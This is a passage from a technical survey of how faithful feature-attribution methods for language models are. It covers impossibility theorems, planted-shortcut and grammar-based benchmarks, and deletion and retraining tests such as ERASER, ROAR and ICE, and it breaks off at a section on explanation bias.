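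The theorem is about the worst case, so scores could still be informative for most models that people train, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. In a simple family of models, $ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the models if the baseline values average zero and their squares average between 0.5 and 1. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text, and used the scores to predict what small changes to a feature would do. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

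The theorem applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

### What escapes the theorem

If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives that slope. The theorem also does not apply to gradients when the changes are very small. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can then reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1.

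Text is a partial exception because a word is either present or absent. With one word and an empty baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$ is exactly the effect of deleting the word. But when words interact, a word's attribution can have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of deletion. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score, even though the word's Shapley value is positive. A user may also want to know what would happen if "decent" replaced "good", which a comparison with an empty text does not show. Integrated Gradients treats embeddings as continuous inputs, so the theorem applies to it directly, but few users ask about a small change to one number in an embedding.

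Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state exactly what they want to know and then test it on the model. To find out whether a feature matters, they can try random values of it and check whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of detecting a change of a given size can be guaranteed. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output while the feature varies over a range of 0.05. If the output changes by 0.01 at some point, it must also differ from its original value at every point less than 0.01 away. Unless the first point is near the edge of the range, these points cover 40% of the range, and five random tests have a 92% chance of hitting at least one of them.

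The share shrinks quickly when several features vary together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach a sensitivity above 90%. Many questions about text take far fewer evaluations. For example, two are enough to find out whether deleting "Posting" changes one prediction.

In response to the restrictions of the usual axioms, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but give up completeness. In the simplest version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. With a single feature, the score is $f(x)$, and the slope cannot be determined from it either. Giving up completeness is therefore not enough to make scores show how changes to the input affect the output.

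### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset, and want the ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts the feature with the higher importance in that model first.
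- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores that sum to the output.

A four-line proof shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated in a lender's data. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must rank one feature above the other, say income above the ratio. If the ranking is stable, income ranks higher for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to the model that relies more on the ratio.

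Caraker and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check confirms that the conclusion follows if two such models exist, a condition they call the Rashomon property. Whether such models exist depends on the data and the training procedure.

The argument that they do exist starts with two interchangeable features, meaning that swapping them throughout the population would leave all its statistics unchanged. Swapping the two inputs of any model that relies more on one feature gives a new model that relies more on the other. The two models are equally good in the sense that they have exactly the same expected error over the whole population.

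Interchangeability is a much stronger condition than correlation. Income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, can be highly correlated and still relate differently to default. Rankings can still change when features are not exactly interchangeable, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their argument that ordinary training will produce both models also assumes that the training procedure is not inherently biased toward either feature. A BERT classifier starts from a network that already treats words differently, so the argument does not directly cover it, although its rankings may still vary between runs.

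The conflict disappears for a single fixed model, because a ranking can be faithful to that model and order every pair of features, apart from exact ties. Stability matters when the ranking is meant to describe the world, for example when a researcher wants to know what predicts loan default. For this purpose, Caraker and colleagues average SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and report ties between features they cannot separate. A loan applicant rejected by one model needs an explanation of that model's decision, and an average would include models that played no part in it. The applicant may still want to know that an equally accurate model could have produced different reasons.

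### Attention averages, attributions add

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a simplified transformer cannot compute a sum of separate word weights, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Because attention weights sum to one, an attention head given "perfect perfect perfect" averages three identical vectors and returns the same vector as for a single "perfect". This holds in every layer, so the model's output is the same however many times the word is repeated. In an additive model that gave "perfect" a weight of 1.5, the output would rise by 1.5 with every copy.

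The theorem does not strictly hold for BERT, because its proof leaves out position information and treats the CLS token as an ordinary word. An actual BERT classifier can use the CLS token to count the copies. If CLS and "perfect" have equal raw attention scores, the share of attention on "perfect" is 1/2 with one copy, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of realistic size could undo the averaging for every possible text, and their experiments with unmodified models support this. They trained transformers on artificial texts in which the log-odds of the label were a sum of word weights. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum approximately.

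They also report the log-odds that a four-layer BERT model gave to five very short texts.

| Text | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

An additive formula that fits the first four rows predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", even if it weights the first and second positions differently.

Leemann and colleagues propose a formula called SLALOM that averages in the same way as attention. Each word $t_i$ gets two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

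$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A word's value is the model's output for that word alone, so "perfect" has a value of 2.5 and "worst" has −2.6. A text with both words gives their relative importance. For the weighted average of their values to be 0, "perfect" needs 51% of the weight, so the two words are almost equally important. In practice, this minimal calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to 5,000 altered texts.

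When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real texts, the best version of SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. But SLALOM's output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the values being averaged. In the two-word model, "not" alone scores 0 and "good" alone scores 2, so SLALOM cannot produce the −1 for "not good". They acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases.

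The theorem gives a reason not to add up the scores of several words to predict the effect of removing them all. Additive scores still have meaning, because Shapley values divide up one output without requiring the model to be additive, and LIME's formula only has to fit the model near one text.

### The case for building explanations in

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who built Steerling-8B, trace the weaknesses of post-hoc explanation to the way people train language models. Ordinary training rewards only accurate prediction, but each post-hoc method depends on some further property of the model. Occlusion works only if the model responds sensibly when a word is missing. A gradient predicts the effect of a larger change well only if the model is nearly linear over that change. A sparse autoencoder is informative only if the model computes with the directions it finds. They accept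 that any of these methods can succeed on a given model, but object that nothing in training guarantees it.

Researchers at Guide Labs consider an explanation faithful only if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input or a concept, and if training has prepared the model for alterations of that kind. They designed Steerling-8B to meet both requirements. The model is trained on text with masked tokens, so it is used to seeing a mask in place of a missing word. Its concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that Guide Labs named and labelled in the training texts beforehand. Each logit is a sum of concept contributions, so the effect of changing one concept's strength can be calculated exactly. Such a sum is linear, which is one of the cases that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

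Users can test whether attribution scores predict how changes to the input affect a model's output, however the model was trained. The guarantee for random testing requires a limit on how fast the output changes with the input, but no special training. Ensuring that the model can handle the altered inputs is harder, but does not always require a new model. For example, a review with one sentence missing, or with "dull" in place of "brilliant", is still ordinary text.

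Building explanations into a model also guarantees less than it may seem to. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the logit would be correct, but the label would leave out gender. The concepts in Steerling-8B sit between the transformer and the final matrix, so the exact sum of their contributions does not explain why the transformer activated them. Two training runs would share the same list of concepts but could still rank two correlated concepts in opposite orders, as in Caraker and colleagues' proof.

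The case for building explanations into a model is stronger for concepts than for words. When a word is deleted, we know exactly what has changed in the input, but when a direction found by a sparse autoencoder is removed, our understanding of the change depends on a name given to the direction afterwards. Training the model with labelled concepts gives that name a firmer basis.

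## Experiments in which the right attribution is known

The theorems on attribution cover whole families of models, but they do not establish how often methods fail on the language models people train. Researchers can investigate this by designing or choosing tasks where they know which tokens should matter, then checking whether a method scores those tokens highest.

Sarpong and Commey note that attribution methods with good scores on model-based tests often miss the words that people marked as evidence in ERASER, a collection of annotated language tasks. The method may be wrong, or the model may have relied on other words, and human annotations alone can't distinguish these cases. Experimenters can remove much of this ambiguity by planting a cue in the training data and checking that the model learned to use it.

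### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had a debugging problem in mind. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". To test whether attribution would reveal such a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues added new tokens to the vocabulary and used them in three ways:

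- **Single token:** a text containing "#0" has label 0, and a text containing "#1" has label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first determines the label.

They copied examples from three datasets (single sentences from film reviews, full reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity), inserted the tokens at random positions in the copies, and set the labels to match. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one special token into some ordinary texts without changing the label.

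The models were tested on texts that each contained a shortcut, to check that they had learned the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so the models could not have worked out the labels from the rest of the text. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

They then applied four types of attribution method to BERT and to an LSTM, a recurrent network. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the short film-review sentences. For a two-token shortcut, the top means the first two places.

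| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

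Integrated Gradients explains the logit here, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found nearly all the planted tokens. Its lowest score on any dataset was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews. On the LSTM, it typically found only one token of a pair, and gradient × input did much better. Success on an easy shortcut also did not reliably predict success on harder ones. On the LSTM with full reviews, gradient × input found the token in the single-token shortcut every time but only 35% of the tokens in the token-in-context shortcut.

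LIME's results depended on what replaced the removed words. It found 88% of the tokens in BERT's context shortcut with the unknown-word token and 62% with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the unknown-word token appears in BERT's training for the classification task, but the mask token does not.

### Why the gradient norm beat Integrated Gradients on BERT

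Much of the difference comes from how a method turns a token's 768 gradients into one score. Taking their mean instead of their norm lowers the result from 0.99 to 0.41, because positive and negative gradients cancel. Similar cancellation can happen when Integrated Gradients sums a token's scores over the embedding dimensions.

The baseline also matters. Integrated Gradients found BERT's single token in 71% of the short sentences when the baseline was the mask token, but in only 29% when it was all-zero embeddings. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so the low score was not due to a poor approximation of the integral.

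Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works better on BERT than on the LSTM because BERT adds each layer's output to a running sum, which may make its gradients less noisy. They did not test this, and it would not explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than the gradient norm on the same model.

The measure somewhat favours the norm. Suppose "#0" comes first and the label is 0. A model might treat "#1" as weak evidence for label 1 and "#0" as stronger evidence for label 0. A signed method would then correctly give "#1" a negative score, but this would put it at the bottom of the ranking and count as a miss. The norm has no sign, so it can rank both tokens at the top. This bias cannot explain the single-token results, because there the planted token should support the label.

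### Joining sentences of different classes

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, tested whether attribution scores have the correct sign. They joined sentences from different classes into one text, called a mosaic, and used each method to explain one of the classes. Scores should be positive on sentences from that class and negative on the others. The TextFocus score is the share of total absolute attribution that has the correct sign, after each sentence's total is divided by its length.

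Suppose a mosaic contains a favourable and an unfavourable sentence, and the method explains the "positive" class. The favourable sentence gets +0.6 and −0.1 per token, and the unfavourable one gets +0.2 and −0.5. The TextFocus score is then $(0.6+0.5)/1.4 = 0.79$. Random attributions score about 0.5.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers.

| Method | Short review sentences | Full reviews | Six emotions |
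|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Other four methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Plain gradients were among the four methods near chance, but this does not contradict the earlier result for BERT. Mariotti and colleagues averaged each token's gradients instead of taking their norm, and averaging also worked badly in the shortcut experiment. The norm would probably not have done well here either, because an unfavourable sentence also strongly influences the "positive" logit. The norm should therefore score both sentences highly and end up near 0.5. Integrated Gradients seems better than the gradient norm at separating support from opposition, although the norm is good at finding influential tokens.

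The poor score of GradientSHAP, another of the four, is harder to explain. With a single baseline and no added noise, GradientSHAP is a random-sample estimate of Integrated Gradients, so the two should roughly agree. The score may be due to the noise or the number of samples used, so it is weak evidence against the method itself.

TextFocus assumes that a sentence contains evidence only for its own class. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that a favourable review may criticise part of a film, in which case a correct attribution lowers the method's score. The test also cannot show whether a method found the right words within a sentence.

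### Using grammar as the answer key

The right attribution can also be known from grammar, in ordinary text rather than artificial inputs such as planted tokens and mosaics. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys". Arras and colleagues used this to build a benchmark of about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each has one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number, like "cabinet", between subject and verb, so a method cannot succeed by choosing the nearest noun. The target is contrastive, meaning that the method has to explain why the model prefers one verb form over the other.

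They compared five methods on six models, using only sentences for which the model chose the correct verb form, and measured accuracy in four ways:

- whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject
- the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a subject token has the highest score, 1/2 if the best one comes second, and so on
- the share of all positive attribution that falls on the subject
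- the share of tokens with the "right" sign, meaning positive for the subject and zero or negative for everything else

The table gives the mean reciprocal ranks.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, attention held constant | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
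| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

The best method changes with the model. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. The gradient norm is slightly ahead on BERT-base but no better than random scores on Llama-3.2-3B. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the models have mostly similar components. Users of a new model therefore have little basis for choosing a method without testing it on that model.

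The columns are not directly comparable, because BERT reads the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while the decoders read only the text before the verb. A typical BERT input has 28 tokens, compared with eight or nine for the decoders, so finding the subject by chance is much harder with BERT.

The sign-based measure was unsuitable. The gradient norm scores 0.04 on BERT because it is never negative, so it marks every token as part of the subject. ALTI-Logit and both versions of LRP also did worse than random scores, which are right half the time. Other words can support the correct verb form. In "These keys to the cabinet", "These" is evidence for a plural verb, but the measure would count a positive score for it as an error.

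Labelling errors in a benchmark can affect scores more than the choice of method. An earlier, similar benchmark, published with ALTI-Logit, labelled the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. In "When it rains, the keys to the cabinet are", this would make "it" the correct token and penalise a method for choosing "keys". ALTI-Logit's reported mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with these labels, and Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 with corrected ones. The difference is twice the gap between the best and second-best methods on that model. Arras and colleagues identified the subjects with an automatic parser, so some errors probably remain.

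### Planted evidence in prompts

A generative model can pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, and an experimenter can write the prompt so that only one example shows which rule is right. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, did this with six models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. In one task, most examples turn two letters into four, which fits both "add two" and "double". A single example turns three letters into five, which fits only "add two". If the model then correctly turns one letter into three, an attribution method should identify this example.

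Removing one example at a time generally worked best, as expected when a single example is decisive. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm usually did best and Integrated Gradients worst. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because the intermediate points between an all-zero input and the real prompt no longer represent the same task. However, they used Integrated Gradients to explain only the correct answer and the other methods to explain the difference between the two candidate answers, so the comparison was not quite fair. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models.

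Even removal often failed to rank the decisive example first. For Gemma-2-2B, it did so in only 50% to 56% of cases on three of the five tasks with competing rules. On these tasks, the model followed the same rule almost every time when the decisive example was missing. Each rule was correct for half of the questions, so the model needed the example only when the other rule was correct. A low score for the example therefore often described the model correctly, although the benchmark counted it as an error.

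More recent tests use longer prompts and models that write out their reasoning. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, asked Qwen3-8B to retrieve values from key-value sentences inserted among distracting text. Other prompts contain chains of variable assignments, where the answer depends on following every step. Their method, also called DeltaTrace, runs the model on the original prompt and on one with the tokens masked, then passes the difference in the answer's log-probability backward. At each operation, it uses the actual change between the two runs instead of a gradient.

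The table shows the percentage of evidence tokens that each method selected. Each method could select 10% of the input, or 30% for the ten-step chain. FlashTrace is another method designed for long answers.

| Method | 2 keys | 8 keys | 2-step chains | 10-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the input | 39 | 1 | 27 | 41 |
| AttnLRP | 21 | 8 | 83 | 77 |
| FlashTrace | 46 | 8 | 72 | 83 |
| DeltaTrace | 67 | 14 | 94 | 91 |

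DeltaTrace found the most evidence in all ten retrieval and chain tasks. It also beat FlashTrace on all ten with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory. On 48 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, with Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences for 42 and DeltaTrace for 41. DeltaTrace's advantage may therefore be smaller on more natural text.

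The figures for eight keys could be low even if the methods found what the model used. The limit stays at 10% of the input however many sentences contain evidence. The measure also counts every token in an inserted sentence, although the model may need only the key and its value.

Pramanik and colleagues built a similar test by joining an irrelevant story to a science passage that contains the answer. HETA ranks first on all four models, but its scores on this measure exceed the possible maximum, so the ranking is not usable evidence.

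### Cues that nobody labelled

The main weakness of all these tests is that they judge attributions, which describe the model, against answers that describe the task. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the researchers also build the model by hand, because models trained on the same data can solve a task in different ways. Bastings and colleagues object that results from hand-built models may not hold for real ones. Their own check is a reasonable compromise, but it is incomplete for the two-token shortcuts. Every text in the check contained the whole shortcut, so a model that followed "#0" and ignored the context token would also have passed. Training on ordinary texts with a single special token discouraged this, but the accuracy figures do not rule it out.

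Pretrained models also have associations from their earlier training. *GECOBench* (2024) tested attributions for BERT on sentences with controlled gender words and found that the model's remaining gender bias affected the results. Retraining different parts of BERT reduced the effect. An attribution method may therefore score lower for correctly showing that the model used a biased association the experimenter had not labelled.

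Planted cues are also much simpler than most natural ones. A token such as "#0" has one meaning and predicts the label perfectly, whereas a reviewer's sarcasm may depend on a whole paragraph. Some methods failed when the shortcut was two tokens instead of one, so success on planted tokens is weak evidence that a method would detect reliance on sarcasm.

Most of these experiments test explanations of correct predictions, but developers often need to explain errors. Both Arras and colleagues and Ye and colleagues excluded wrong answers, and Mariotti and colleagues built their main mosaics from correctly classified sentences. When they used misclassified sentences instead, the scores were lower and varied more. It is unclear how much of this was due to the methods, because a model that misclassifies a sentence has probably responded to evidence in it for the wrong class.

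## Deletion tests on ordinary models

When nobody has planted a cue, researchers usually test an attribution by deleting the words it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. The test can be run on any classifier and any text, but the result also depends on how the model handles text with missing words.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two most common measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects:

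$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

A good selection of words has high comprehensiveness, meaning the prediction weakens without them, and low sufficiency, meaning they are enough on their own to support the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues evaluate a ranking by averaging each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

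A deletion curve shows the probability as words are removed one at a time, starting with those ranked most important. An insertion curve shows the probability as words are added to an empty text in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly.

In the two-word model, the probability of "unfavourable" is 0.73 for "not good", 0.12 for "good" and 0.50 for "not" or an empty text. Selecting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of $0.73-0.12=0.61$ and a sufficiency of $0.73-0.50=0.23$. Selecting "good" gives 0.23 and 0.61, so "not" is the better choice on both measures. These tests use only the order of the scores, so occlusion and Shapley values, which both rank "not" first, get the same result even though they disagree about the sign of "good".

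The two measures can also conflict. If "superb" and "brilliant" are each enough for a positive prediction, selecting "superb" gives 0 on both measures, which is ideal for sufficiency and poor for comprehensiveness.

Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues compare with these measures, does use the size of the scores. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Which method does better depends on the deletions we choose. If we delete one word at a time from "not good", infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 2.25 for Shapley values. If we delete both words together, it is 9 for occlusion and 0 for Shapley values.

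### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that a model may change its prediction because the remaining text is strange, not because it lost important information. *ERASER* deletes up to half of the tokens, and few models were trained on text like that.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* shows how large this effect can be for images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 64%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information.

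Comparing two rankings on the same model removes part of the problem, since the test deletes the same number of words for each. But deleting the words that one ranking puts first may leave stranger text, for instance if they include all the verbs, and that ranking would then seem more faithful than it is.

### Retraining on the reduced data

The same paper proposes a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new models from scratch and measures their accuracy. By this test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random, while SquareGrad and VarGrad were much better.

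ROAR can underrate a faithful explanation when the input contains redundant information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely only on "great", so a faithful explanation would highlight that word. But after that word is removed, a new model can learn to use "liked", and accuracy stays high.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the test to text and addressed this problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). Their Recursive ROAR masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores and masks the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked". The table shows how much faster performance fell than with random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. A value of zero or less means the method did no better than random masking.

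| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient norm | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 16 | 8 | 38 | 26 | 33 |
| Full film reviews | 30 | 3 | 33 | 25 | 35 |
| Inference between sentences | 37 | 19 | −14 | 51 | 57 |
| Artificial stories with questions | 78 | 73 | 26 | 34 | −28 |

No method is consistently best, and the same method can do well on one task and worse than random on another, so Madsen and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend one in general. They also found that most of the loss in performance came from the first 10% or 20% of tokens removed, so the ranking of the remaining tokens may mean little.

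Retraining also lets the masking leak information about the label. If the method correctly identifies "bad" as important in negative reviews, masking removes the word from those reviews but leaves it in positive ones. The new model can then learn to associate "bad" with positive reviews. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

A more basic limitation is that ROAR tests retrained models rather than the model being explained. Researchers can use it to choose a method for a type of model and task, but not to confirm an explanation of a particular prediction.

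### Preparing the model for masks

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) avoids repeated retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked inputs before the deletion test. Half of each batch stays intact, and the other half has a random share of its tokens masked, from 0% to 100%. The test then runs directly on the fine-tuned model.

To check that the masked test texts are in-distribution for the model, they compare its activations on these texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. They note that this check can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

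On RoBERTa models for 16 datasets, methods that mask tokens generally scored higher on faithfulness than gradient methods. This is partly expected, because the deletion test makes the same kind of change to the input as the masking methods. One masking method searches for the masking order that gives the best test result, so its good score shows that the search worked but is not independent evidence for the explanation.

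This approach suits developers who can plan for it. Someone who must explain a model already in use would have to fine-tune a replacement, which might rely on different words.

### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Soft metrics use the full range of scores, from 0 to 1, which was meant to make the altered text less strange. Soft sufficiency keeps each token's embedding with probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps it with probability one minus the score. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to the change when every embedding is zero.

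Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an attribution method can get better soft sufficiency without identifying the important words, because a method with higher average scores keeps more words. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18, and random scores had the better soft sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089).

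Huang and Chan's correction raises the scores to a single power for each method, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 1.6 without changing the order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

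With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, as they should. The corrected comprehensiveness is less convincing, because random scores averaged 0.78 on one model, above attention weights at 0.77, and scored higher than plain gradients on the other.

Huang and Chan's attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depends on BoolQ, where some values exceed 2. Averaged over the other four datasets, attention weights score 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55.

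The correction also does not resolve the original objection. Each random draw in Huang and Chan's formula either keeps an embedding or erases it completely, so the model still receives texts with missing tokens. Huang and Chan acknowledge that these inputs may differ from natural text.

### Noiser and answerability

The flaw in soft metrics affects the evidence for newer attribution methods. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and searches for the largest amount that leaves the prediction unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and scores the token by how much the output's probability falls. The small, fixed amount of noise is meant to keep the altered inputs close to familiar ones.

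The Noiser paper tested its method on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On sentences that end in a fact, such as the sport LeBron James plays, Noiser's average faithfulness score was 1.81, compared with 0.59 for the next-best method. But this score uses the uncorrected soft metrics, so Noiser's lead could reflect better attributions, higher average attribution scores or both. Only a comparison that keeps the same share of words for each method would separate these explanations.

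Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also introduced a measure called answerability. They give a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, only the half of the words with the highest attribution scores and check whether it can produce the original model's answer. The judge succeeded on 51% of examples when occlusion selected the words, 45% with Noiser and 39% with LIME. Noiser scored highest on a second version, which adds up the attribution on the selected words when the judge succeeds (0.44 against 0.36 for occlusion), but this version favours methods that concentrate their scores on few words.

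A judge can answer "basketball" from the words "LeBron James" and "sport" whether or not the original model used them. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues therefore present answerability as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Comparison with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.19 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *ERASER*, LIME reached this value on film reviews with a BERT-based model, while random attribution scores reached 0.06. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test for each text.

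ICE keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the prediction they preserve. Suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. The two words preserve $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)=79\%$ of the signal. ICE repeats this with 50 random token sets of the same size. If the explanation preserves more signal than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

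Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with passages from other examples, a method they call retrieval infill. The table shows some win rates for attention weights.

| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference between sentences | 86% | 43% |
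| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference between sentences | 77% | 78% |

The 44-point gap in the first row shows that comparison with random words does not reliably cancel the effect of unfamiliar text, contrary to what Basu and Chakraborty suggest. Their advice to report both results is sound, and a high win rate under both is better evidence than a high win rate under only one.

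In the English deletion tests, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 involved gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful". The term is too strong for many of them, since half of the 18 have win rates between 45% and 50%. ICE also counts ties as losses, so on short texts, where a random set may contain the same words as the explanation, a method that performs at chance will score slightly under 50%. The 30% win rate for gradients on GPT-2 in the inference task is much harder to dismiss.

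ICE also tested whether more faithful explanations agree better with the words people marked as evidence. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on the inference task, every correlation between win rate and human agreement was below 0.04 in absolute value. This is good evidence against using human agreement as a substitute for a faithfulness test. The two could still be related, because the result covers only one dataset and noise in the win rates for single texts would also push the correlations towards zero.

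Random rankings are also a useful baseline for generated text. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients beat random orders on 91% of generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. These results correlated only weakly with how far the scores missed the correct total (−0.26 and −0.22), so scores that fail to add up can still rank tokens usefully. Sarpong and Commey note that complete methods trivially pass a test of whether scores add up.

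### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods often highlight different words in the same text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether some of these differences come from biases toward certain token positions or types. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences, such as random commas and full stops, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the models performed at chance.

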